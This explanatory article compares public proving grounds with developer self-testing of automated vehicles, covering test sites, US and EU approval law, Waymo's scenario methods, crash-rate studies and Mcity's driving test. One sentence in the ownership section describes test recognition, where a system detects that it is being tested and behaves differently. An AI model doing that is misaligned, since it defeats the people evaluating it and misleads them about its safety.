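# Public proving grounds and developer self-testing for autonomous systems

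## Test tracks, public roads and who owns them

A proving ground is a site closed to ordinary traffic where engineers test vehicles or other machines under controlled conditions. Carmakers have run private ones since the 1920s. Over roughly the past decade, American states and public universities have added others, mostly for self-driving cars. People call these public proving grounds, a loose term that covers sites owned by a government or public university and sites built mainly with public money, whoever owns them now. Companies that make self-driving cars still do much of their testing themselves, in software, on private courses and on public streets. People disagree about whether this division of labour is sensible, and the dispute has since spread to drones and general-purpose AI models, though the record is fullest for cars.

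An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, without a human driver watching the road. Most of the automation in private cars falls short of that. Engineers and regulators classify driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, using a scale from the standards body SAE International. According to *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, a Level 2 car steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain places or traffic, and the driver must take over when it reaches those limits. A Level 4 car needs nobody at the wheel within its limits, and companies run Level 4 taxis in cities such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere, but nobody has deployed one.

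Those limits are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work. A domain might be "mapped city streets, up to 45 mph, day or night, no snow". The domain determines which tests are worth running. Testing for skids on ice is of little use for a taxi that doesn't operate in winter, though you would still want to know whether the taxi detects when snow starts to fall.

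### One pedestrian, three places

Suppose an automated car is doing 40 mph, about 18 metres a second, on a dry street at night. A person in a dark coat steps out from between parked vans 32 metres ahead. Yielding to someone who crosses away from a crosswalk is a behavioral competency, a driving skill that a system must show. A written description of the event, with adjustable values for speed, distance, walking pace and lighting, is a scenario.

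A car's stopping distance is d = vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes engage and a its deceleration. At 40 mph, with a delay of half a second and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in just under 32 metres. If the delay is a full second because the software was slow to recognise a dark shape as a person, a car that would have stopped just in time hits the pedestrian at about 25 mph.

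Simulation is the cheapest way to look for that half second. A computer can run the scenario thousands of times overnight, moving the pedestrian a little closer or the lamp a little further off each time, until it finds the values at which the car no longer stops. *Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Webster, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an inventory for the US Army of thirty American sites, describes a "digital twin" of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. Developers can script scenarios on this software copy of the site's roads without going there. But somebody has to specify how a dark coat looks to a camera under a street lamp, and if that input is wrong, every run will be wrong.

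Closed-course testing puts a real vehicle through staged events on a proving ground, often with dummies or robots in place of other road users. The test uses the vehicle's real headlamps, camera and brakes, and engineers can send the same dummy out at the same distance twenty times while changing one thing. The equipment has become elaborate. Webster and colleagues list moving mannequins at Mcity, the University of Michigan's site, and simulated children and deer at a track in Ohio. SunTrax in Florida has a sealed chamber with manufactured rain, fog and smoke, and Virginia Tech's Smart Roads have 88 weather-making towers. Employees of Waymo, the robotaxi company, have played pedestrians on its course at a former air base. But each run takes minutes, so a developer gets dozens of runs where simulation gives thousands, and dummies do only what their programmers thought of.

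On-road testing takes place on public roads among people who have not agreed to take part. A pedestrian may hesitate, turn back, or drop a phone in the lane. The developer cannot arrange such an encounter, and a test car may drive a very long way before it meets one at night at 32 metres. If the software then reacts half a second late, the car may injure or kill someone, so developers usually begin with a safety driver at the wheel. They can later load the car's log into the simulator and vary it, so results from one of the three places can be used in the others.

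Test tracks and public roads sometimes overlap or connect. The Curiosity Lab in Peachtree Corners, Georgia, has a 1.5-mile test track that runs through a technology park where people live and work. At Virginia Tech, a connecting road lets cars drive from the closed course into live traffic.

### Who owns, who pays, who designs, who sees

In arguments about test tracks, "public" can refer to who owns the site, who pays for it, who designs the test or who sees the result. A site can be public in one of these ways and private in the rest.

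Honda owns the Transportation Research Center in East Liberty, Ohio, but a nonprofit arm of Ohio State University, a public university, runs it. According to Transportation Research Center Inc.'s *Basic Financial Statements* for the year to June 2024, the State of Ohio developed the center, opened it in 1974 and sold it to Honda in 1988 as an inducement to build a second car plant in the state. Honda paid $31 million, according to Ohio State University's *Honda-Ohio State Research*. The university then created the nonprofit, TRC Inc., to manage the center for many customers. Honda received the fees for using the track until the end of 2017. Since January 2018, TRC Inc. has leased the site from Honda for a 15-year term and kept the fees.

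Most of the money comes from customers. Four companies and one government agency provided $44.6 million of the $68.4 million that TRC Inc. earned from operations in fiscal 2024. But public money has also returned. Heeps (2017) reported that the State of Ohio and Ohio State University would provide $45 million for the first phase of the SMART Center, a 540-acre course for automated vehicles. In *State, university leaders break ground on largest autonomous vehicle testing center*, Booker and Nestor called it the largest of its kind in North America for year-round testing. The center lies in the infield of the older grounds, so public money appears to have paid for a track on land owned by a carmaker.

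The term "public money" also needs care, because public support can come from tolls or land as well as taxes. In Florida, the state's toll-road agency was designing, building and funding the $42 million SunTrax track, according to the Central Florida Development Council's *Partnerships Provide Bright Future for SunTrax, Auburndale, Florida Polytechnic* (2018). The track was originally meant for testing toll equipment. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Innovative SunTrax Center Celebrates Grand Opening* (2023) traces the idea to the search for a single transponder that would work on toll roads across the country. Tolls presumably paid for more of the track than taxes did. Elsewhere, the public contribution is land. At least six of the thirty sites in the Army inventory are on former military land, and some of those are private tracks.

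Who designs a test on a public proving ground depends on who has booked the track. Developer self-testing is testing that the developer designs, runs and judges, wherever it takes place, so a carmaker that rents a state-owned track, writes the scenarios and judges the outcome is still testing itself. A third-party test is one that somebody other than the developer or its customer designs and judges. Both kinds can happen at the same site, since the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has a research and test center on an Ohio proving ground that carmakers also rent. Outside designers also have to consider secrecy, because a fixed, familiar test invites test recognition, in which a system detects that it is in a test, or its developer builds it to do so, and behaves differently as a result.

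Test results usually go to whoever paid for the track time. State and local government leaders, university researchers and industry partners founded the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, but American Center for Mobility's *About ACM* advertises a "confidential, real-world test environment". Ann Arbor SPARK's *At 10 Years Old, American Center for Mobility Is a Proving Ground* (2026) says of the testing there that "most of it, by design, you will never hear about." This fits the original plan for the site. When the land changed hands, the State of Michigan's *Sale of Willow Run site closes, American Center for Mobility moves forward* (2016) listed "self-certification" among the purposes of the future track. By contrast, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, tests cars on its own private track and publishes the ratings, which makes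 its track more useful to a member of the public who wants to know whether a car is safe.

### Eight sites

The Army inventory is a good starting list, but it draws only on public documents, and parts were out of date when it came out in March 2024. It dates the American Center for Mobility to 2016, when construction began, while the center gives 2017. It also lists Mcity as having more than 16 miles of road on 32 acres. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *MCity Test Site, Michigan* gives 16 acres of roads and related structures, which is more plausible.

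SunTrax is one of two sites that have changed a good deal. The inventory listed its infield as due to open in 2021, and the site held its official opening in June 2023. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Governor Ron DeSantis Highlights Florida's One-of-a-Kind Facility* (2026) describes it as a 775-acre campus that will also test electric air taxis. The state sought a contractor to run the site in the Florida Department of Transportation's *SunTrax Test Facility Operator* (2025), but the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Tours SunTrax* still describes the state as the operator.

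GoMentum's roads belong to a former naval weapons station. Lopez (2026) reported in May that the city of Concord expects to acquire about 2,422 acres of it from the Navy for housing and businesses, with roughly 2,600 more going to the county and a parks district. Together these make up the about 5,000 acres that the inventory lists for GoMentum, so that figure probably covers the whole station and not just the part where cars drove. The station was still awaiting redevelopment in August, according to Local News Matters' *Concord council signs off on three-year security deal for former weapons station* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone still tests vehicles there.

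The last two rows of the table lie outside the inventory, which covers only the United States.

| Site | Owner | Operator | Size | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity, Michigan | University of Michigan, a public university | University of Michigan | 32 acres | 2015 |
| American Center for Mobility, Michigan | Willow Run Arsenal of Democracy Landholdings, a partnership that bought the land in 2016 | American Center for Mobility, a nonprofit | 500 acres | 2017 |
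| GoMentum Station, California | US Navy, with transfers to local bodies under way | Contra Costa Transportation Authority at launch; now unclear | About 5,000 acres, probably the whole weapons station | 2015 |
| SunTrax, Florida | Florida Department of Transportation | Florida Department of Transportation | 475 acres in 2023; 775 with the aviation site | 2019 (oval track); 2023 (official opening) |
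| Transportation Research Center, Ohio | Honda, since 1988 | TRC Inc., part of Ohio State University | 4,500 acres | 1974 |
| Chelsea Proving Grounds, Michigan | Stellantis, formerly Fiat Chrysler | Stellantis | 4,000 acres | 1954; $30 million automated-driving facility in 2018 |
| K-City, South Korea | South Korean government | Korea Transportation Safety Authority | About 80 acres | 2018 |
| AstaZero, Sweden | RISE, a state-owned research institute | AstaZero, its subsidiary | About 500 acres | 2014 |

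### Two legal routes to the road

Track tests matter to the public only if their results have consequences, and the law on selling cars largely determines whether they do. Under the US system of self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and may then sell it without prior approval. NHTSA writes the standards, can obtain vehicles to check them, and can require a recall if it finds a breach or a dangerous defect. The standards cover equipment such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and were mostly written for vehicles with a human driver. The Congressional Research Service found no standardized way of evaluating the safety of Levels 2 to 4 as of March 2026. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can therefore satisfy the federal rules without any outside examination of how it drives, although some states impose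 their own conditions. A manufacturer that wants to leave out the controls can petition for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA also invites companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Thirty-three had submitted one by March 2026, and 24 of these were publicly available. Crash reporting is compulsory, and since 2021 companies have had to report certain crashes in which the automation was in use within the preceding 30 seconds.

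Under type approval, the rule in the European Union and many other places, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone sells it. In the EU, the manufacturer applies to the approval authority of a member state, which checks the type against the common rules with the help of a technical service, a laboratory that the authority has designated. The technical service performs the required tests or watches the manufacturer perform them, quite possibly on the manufacturer's own track. Approval in one member state generally allows sales in all of them, and the manufacturer must then build every car to match the approved type. No list of track tests could cover everything an automated car will meet, so approval of an ADS also relies heavily on documents. The most important is the safety case, the developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated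 use. The authority examines the safety case for weaknesses.

Some people think developers should do the testing, because they know their systems best and answer for them afterwards through recalls and lawsuits. Others want the public to set its own driving test and run it on publicly owned tracks. Still others want an authority to approve each system before sale, based on evidence the authority has checked, but see no need for the authority to own a track.

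## The case for letting developers test their own systems

People who favour developer self-testing usually begin with the developer's knowledge of its own system. The company that built an automated driving system knows how it perceives the road and where it has struggled, and has the driving records engineers need to build useful tests. It also changes the software often, so outside test results may apply to a version no longer in use. The company also has a financial reason to test carefully, because it pays when the system hurts someone. This incentive is especially strong for robotaxis, which have no driver to share the blame, although a lawsuit comes only after an injury.

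*The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*, a commentary from the free-market Reason Foundation, gives a sympathetic account of engineers putting parts of this case to a federal panel in June 2020. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project before co-founding its rival Aurora, described a loop in which developers record real traffic from human-driven cars, run the recordings through a simulator many times to produce more difficult situations, then check the software on the road again. He thought this far more efficient than relying on simulators and closed courses alone. George Nichols, who chaired SAE International's committee on automated driving, said carmakers have always tried new models on public roads, but conceded that trained people did the steering and braking in those tests. Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought that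 machine learning made it harder to be confident in a system and that limited resources made it hard to manage without real roads. Chris Gerdes of Stanford, whose team was still working on closed tracks with racing drivers, wanted road tests eventually because without them the team would not know how wrong its models were.

All four were defending tests on public roads, which is not quite the same as defending a developer's right to judge its own results. The Reason Foundation commentary also criticises the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, for wanting to keep prototypes off public roads until detailed national rules exist. Federal agencies normally adopt technical standards written by private bodies, which need test experience to write them. In Reason Foundation's view, a ban would therefore delay those rules. This is a fair point about the order of events,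 but it leaves open who should judge the results once the standards exist.

*Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo engineers Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes putting a Waymo car through nine standard track tests from NHTSA and Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars. Both bodies had written the tests for driver-assistance features such as automatic braking. In one, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. The Waymo's sensors detected the dummy before it reached its hiding place, and the car slowed down, so the emergency never happened. The car also slowed for an intersection that appeared on its map of the track. To produce the emergency, the engineers deleted the intersection from the map, covered the track's road signs, parked two more vehicles in the way and blocked the gaps underneath them. In another test, they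 had a vehicle cut in 3 metres ahead instead of 7.5. The Waymo did not touch anything in any run.

Schnelle and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are "far from sufficient" for showing that an automated driving system is safe. An outsider would need to know which features of a scene the software reacts to, and companies treat much of that as a trade secret. The next software update could also invalidate the result. In addition, the robot platform that carries the dummy car could not brake harder than about 0.5 g without damaging its wheels. These are good reasons to involve the developer, but doing so carries a risk. The engineers acknowledge that whoever draws the car's map for a track test could tamper with the outcome, and Waymo drew the map in this campaign.

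### Waymo's method, from crash records to release

Waymo would rather have people rely on its own programme of scenarios, run mostly in simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the part of the programme that deals with other people's mistakes, in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve.

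The engineers first combine the elements of a traffic scene: who is involved, where each party starts and ends up, what signs or signals apply, and who turns where. They drop combinations that cannot produce a conflict or that fall outside the operational design domain. They then check the list against federal crash databases, which cover many kinds of crash but contain little about the seconds before one. They get that detail from video and sensor recordings of ordinary people driving and from Waymo's own fleet data.

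Waymo used its fleet data to design new tests when it moved from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Its cars had met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and crowds of more than twenty were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. Scooter and skateboard riders passed close by at speed 17 times as often. Engineers therefore wrote scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. A public examiner could have thought of these scenarios too, but would have found it harder to know how common they were.

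Next, staff act out many of the scenes on a closed course. They rehearse with one vehicle or person moving at a time and mark a line that nobody may cross. Mannequins replace people in scenes that are too dangerous. The car records each scene with its real sensors, and engineers replay the recording through each new version of the software, often moving the other car or the pedestrian closer than would have been safe on the course. Replaying the recordings also tests perception, the step in which software interprets what the sensors detect. Waymo's earlier simulator left that step out, a weakness noted in *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019). For scenes that no track can offer, such as a conflict with a tram, the engineers generate artificial sensor data.

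The pass mark comes from a computer model of a driver who is sober and never looks away from the danger. Waymo calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its response time is roughly

t = c + kr

where r is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, and c and k are constants that researchers fitted to recordings of real drivers. This t corresponds to the delay in the earlier stopping-distance formula. Lowering c gives a quicker model driver and a harder test, and Waymo uses a lower c for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turned out best, a luxury no human has. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, according to Kusano and colleagues, it would have prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it was the one responding to somebody else's error.

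Engineers sort the scenarios into groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. Within each group, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver, though it does not have to beat the model in every scenario. Scoring by group keeps good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury reaches 5% in a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

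For the launch in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists and the rest vehicles. The software passed, but readers cannot tell by how much because Kusano and colleagues give no collision totals for either the software or the model driver.

They do describe a check on the simulator. Before each new driverless launch, staff re-run about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, and the car keeps driving itself even if it is about to hit the dummy. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track does. This check is sensible and errs on the side of caution, but it works only with soft targets such as mannequins. It therefore leaves out most or all of the conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the set.

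Waymo requires more than passing these tests before it puts a car on the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) lists other inputs to the decision, including hazard analysis, tests of the brakes and sensors, and "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic. A board of Waymo executives resolves safety questions and approves new activities. The company now refers to a safety case as the basis for judging whether its system is ready. In each new area, staff first drive by hand, then let the software drive with a trained operator on board. Waymo removes the operator only when it has decided that the system is ready there. By September 2020 the company had logged over 20 million self-driving miles, only 74,000 of them without a human driver.

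### Who chooses the scenarios

A company that designs its own tests can leave out hard scenarios without meaning to. Waymo partly addresses this by using outside crash data and by checking each group of scenarios with the model driver. Engineers run the model at several response times and check whether slower versions fail significantly more often. If they don't, the scenarios in that group are too easy or too hard to distinguish good driving from bad, and the engineers add more. Because this check uses only the model driver, nobody can use it to favor scenarios that Waymo's software handles well.

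Road testing gave a more revealing check of the scenario library. When a test driver takes over, Waymo simulates what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) also used this "what if" method to count collisions that a driver had prevented. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, engineers reviewed 419 collisions simulated this way in which the other party initiated the conflict. The library did not cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking spot or driveway in a way the engineers had not anticipated. They added scenarios for the missing cases.

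Supporters of self-testing are right that only a company with a fleet and its logs would have found those gaps, but critics are also right that an experienced developer's library still missed a quarter of the collisions its own test drivers had run into. The critics' objection applies to any fixed set of scenarios, including one that a government might write. Still, it suggests that someone outside Waymo should see how large the gaps are before each launch. At present, outsiders learn only what the company publishes.

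Waymo deliberately leaves sensor failures and dangers created by the car itself out of this set of tests, and examines them by other methods. Its cars have since made mistakes around school buses and in construction zones, where danger often arises even when no one else makes a sudden move.

Interpreting the test results also takes judgement. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software did worse than the previous release. Engineers found that it was braking harder and earlier, whereas the old version had passed close to the pedestrian. They considered this more cautious, and the software still met the standard, so they did no further tests. The explanation is plausible, and an outside examiner might never have worked it out, but people want a second opinion on this sort of decision. Waymo has recently made one part of the process easier to inspect. According to Walford (2026),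 in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, it developed a newer model driver, ReD, with researchers at TU Delft and is releasing the research code to academics. They can now examine that benchmark, though not the full set of scenarios.

### Castle and the Arizona ground

Waymo has doubts about standard track tests but still uses tracks. Its older course, Castle, is on part of a former air base in California. Merced County appears to own the land and rents it to the company, so Castle may well be a private operation on public land, though the current terms are unclear.

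In June 2026 Waymo bought a much larger site northwest of Phoenix. Phoenix Business Journal's *Waymo acquires 5,458-acre proving grounds site in $220M deal* (2026) reports that Chrysler once tested cars there. The seller was a company linked to Apple, which had paid $125 million for the land in 2021 and used it for a car project it later abandoned, according to Electrek's *Waymo buys Apple's abandoned self-driving car proving ground for $220M* (2026). The site has a four-mile oval, a freeway course and a 115-acre mock city, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo Just Bought Apple's Secret Car Test Track For $220 Million*. Walford reports that Waymo plans to test cars there with nobody at the wheel, check steering and braking systems, and train staff.

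The price is about five times the budget for Florida's SunTrax. Waymo evidently values closed-course testing highly when it controls the course and can use the recordings. Few other developers could spend as much, so smaller companies that want to work the same way will probably have to rent a course.

### Crash rates on the road

If self-testing works, cars developed this way should crash less than human drivers do. The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

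Companies have to report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, while people often don't report real crashes, so raw counts make automated cars look worse. The researchers read the companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and classed a crash as "police-reportable" if they judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of 736 public-road crashes met that standard. Sixty-four of those involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

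Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often. The last figure is useful because Waymo's collision tests don't account for the risk of being rear-ended after braking hard.

Some of the advantage may come from where and how the cars operated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the study period, and that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash.

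Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Its human benchmark comes from police records for the same cities, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymos drive most. For the any-injury figure, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. This correction is reasonable, but without it the published human rate of 3.77 crashes per million miles would be about 2.56. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

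| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | Not covered | 87% fewer |
| All cities covered | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

The two columns measure different things, so some difference is expected, but the gap in San Francisco stands out. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. Waymo's high figure depends partly on its human benchmark for the city, which at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles is more than three times Phoenix's. The choice of benchmark can evidently change a city's result considerably. In Austin, the IIHS sample was too small to tell much.

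Still, an insurers' research body and Waymo itself both find a large overall reduction in crashes, which came about without any federal driving test. This is the best single argument for self-testing. It shows that Waymo's decisions about when to remove the driver were broadly sound in the places studied, at least for common crashes. Deaths are too rare for these totals to show much about them. The reduction is weaker evidence about which parts of Waymo's method made the difference. Good sensors and slow expansion could account for much of it even if the scenario tests added little.

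### What one company's record leaves out

Waymo is also only one developer. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, 10 involving Zoox cars and 10 involving other companies' cars. They could not calculate crash rates for these companies, because developers must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The other companies might be as safe as Waymo or several times worse. A company with a poor crash rate also has less reason to publish its mileage, so the public record probably overrepresents careful developers.

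The same problem affects the method, since another developer could use a few hundred scenarios and a slower model driver and call the result a pass. Waymo's published work shows what a capable company can do when it tests its own systems, but self-certification does not require others to do the same.

IIHS wants a better national system for collecting crash and mileage data, and many supporters of self-testing could accept one. Developers would still run their own tests, and outsiders could compare how the vehicles perform on the road. But a poor autonomous system would stand out only after it had driven enough miles and had enough crashes.

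## The case for a public driving test on a public track

People who want a public driving test object to that wait because the people who get hurt in the meantime never agreed to take part. The test's best-known advocate in the United States is Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, the University of Michigan's proving ground in Ann Arbor. In October 2024 he called for a national driver's test that self-driving vehicles would have to pass before they could use public roads. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, reports his complaint that American vehicle regulation is "reactive". Much of the concern comes from two crashes. In 2018 an Uber test car with a backup driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Center for Auto Safety shares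 the concern and wants a ban on prototypes, which goes further than Liu's proposal.

A common test would also let people compare systems. As long as companies set their own tests, a city has little basis for preferring one robotaxi to another. An examiner with no stake in the result could put them all through the same events. Feng Guo of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute criticizes road records in the university's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, because companies launch in places that suit their cars. He argues that a fair comparison would use the situations ordinary drivers face. The insurers' study of Waymo partly addressed this problem by comparing its cars with human drivers from the same areas, but it cannot show how the cars would perform elsewhere.

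Liu intends the test as a minimum standard. It might check that a car can turn left without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign and yield to a small pedestrian. He thinks any company ready for large-scale deployment should find this easy, so he doesn't expect the test to slow anyone down. He accepts that no test could prevent every crash. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Nearly all driving happens in ordinary conditions, so this figure is less striking than it looks. Still, a car that can't handle a stop sign is unfit for the road, and a basic test could keep it off even if the test were too crude to rank the better systems.

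A public track would also widen access. Small firms cannot buy a proving ground as Waymo did, and a regulator without a track has to rely on other people's tests. Mcity makes a specially equipped Lincoln available to startups and others, according to TTNews' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*, and it opened the site to remote users in 2024. Access is the only one of these arguments that requires a publicly owned track; an insurers' track could provide a neutral examiner just as well.

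Mcity's own leaders do not insist on a public site. In *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, an op-ed in The Hill, Liu and Mcity's managing director, Greg McGuire, write that industry or third parties could run the test at any suitably equipped site, and that manufacturers could then self-certify. That would make the test easier to adopt, but a developer using neutral scenarios could still be its own examiner.

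Mcity traces its work on a driving test to the Uber death and a fatal Tesla crash in California a few days later. Its director at the time, Huei Peng, responded with a track-based procedure, though he conceded in *Mcity ABC Test* (2019) that automated vehicles would eventually have to face public highways too. By 2021, Mcity was offering the procedure to carmakers and regulators as an independent check before any driving on public roads (University of Michigan, *First demonstration of Mcity’s test concept for highly automated vehicles*). Mcity's leaders have differed over whether to make a test compulsory. Peng was content to do without a government mandate, according to Metromode's *By creating safety best practices, Mcity builds public trust in AVs*. Liu would prefer one, though he has allowed that a voluntary test might be enough.

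### The competency test

Mcity's current assessment has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test covers hazards that testers already know about, and the Driving Intelligence Test is meant to find unknown ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version and calls the competency test the Driver Licensing Test, which is a clearer name. In both parts, the examiner treats the car as a black box and judges only how it drives.

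One competency is responding to a car that cuts in from the next lane. Each case is defined by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. The researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a dataset of recorded traffic to see which combinations of gap and speed difference occur. For each combination, they calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a crash, then graded the case by how hard human drivers brake in such events. A cut-in that needs less than 0.27 metres per second squared of braking is trivial. Up to 1.96 is low-risk, up to 4.41 is medium-risk and up to 7.06 is high-risk. Anything above that is infeasible because the tyres could not grip a dry road well enough.

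For a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, the high-risk band starts at a required braking of 3.78 m/s². If a car doing 40 mph has a pedestrian in a dark coat 32 metres ahead, it needs to brake at about 5 m/s² if it responds at once, which makes this a high-risk case. If it waits a full second, it needs about 11 m/s², and a crash is unavoidable.

Some cases need a measure other than braking. When an oncoming vehicle drifts across the centre line, the researchers grade the case by the time available to change lanes. At turns and roundabouts, they also consider whether the car could accelerate to avoid a collision. They don't grade the cases involving traffic lights or a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane.

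Where cases are graded, the testers discard the trivial and infeasible ones and sample the rest, most densely among the hard ones. They run each case three times because the software may behave differently each time. A system fails a competency if it collides in any run, and it fails the whole test if it fails any competency. This is stricter than Waymo's comparison with a model driver, which tolerates some collisions. High-risk cases require harder braking than about 99% of the recorded drivers used, so a good human driver might fail some of them.

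Liu and colleagues aim for 95% confidence that a car which passes the sampled cases has the competency. To reach that figure, they assume that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones, and they define "similar" more narrowly as the cases get harder. Their own results give some reason to doubt this assumption. In one case, where a vehicle turned right in front of the test car, the software failed to avoid a collision in the run that began 1.25 seconds from impact, but avoided one in the two runs that began at 1.26 to 1.28 seconds. A failure that depends on hundredths of a second could easily lie between two sampled cases.

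### Hostile traffic and importance sampling

The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in continuous simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes. Because crashes are so rare in normal traffic, a faithful simulation would spend almost all its time on uneventful driving. The researchers therefore make the traffic more dangerous, then correct the estimated crash rate to account for the added danger.

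The researchers first simulate ordinary traffic. The simulated drivers behave like people in recordings of real roads, except that each occasionally overlooks one of its six nearest neighbours for a short time. The researchers adjust these lapses until the simulated crashes resemble real ones in number and type. In the simulated Mcity, these drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data.

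To make the traffic hostile, the simulator picks the vehicle that poses the greatest danger to the test car at each moment. It scores each move this vehicle could make by multiplying the probability of the move by the chance that it would end in a crash. It then makes the highest-scoring moves more frequent, while the other vehicles drive normally.

The raw crash rate is now far too high. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, corrects it by giving each crash a weight:

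crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated laps, and xᵢ is everything the other vehicles did on lap i. C(xᵢ) is 1 if the test car crashed on that lap and 0 if it didn't. P(xᵢ) is the probability of those events in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the hostile version.

Suppose that in ordinary traffic another driver cuts in dangerously on one lap in 10,000, and the test car crashes half of those times. Its true crash rate is one in 20,000 laps, so a tester who ran 1,000 ordinary laps would probably see no crash. If the tester instead stages the cut-in on one lap in five, 1,000 laps will include about 200 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, because the cut-in is 2,000 times rarer in ordinary traffic. The estimated crash rate is then 100 × 0.0005/1,000, or 0.00005 per lap, which matches the true rate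 of one in 20,000.

In an early trial of the technique, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) tested two artificial drivers in simulated highway traffic, both naturalistic and hostile (*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*). The hostile traffic gave accident rates as accurate as those from the naturalistic traffic, many times faster.

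However, the weights correct only for the hostility the testers added. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate, and running more laps won't reveal the mistake. Matching the simulation to human crash records helps, but those records cover situations in which people crash and contain little about harmless events that a computer might mishandle.

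### Autoware in the simulated Mcity

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many researchers use. The software passed 6 of the 14 competencies. All the results in the table come from a computer simulation of Mcity. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every vehicle and person, so these are failures of decision-making, and the test could not have revealed failures of perception.

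| Competency | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
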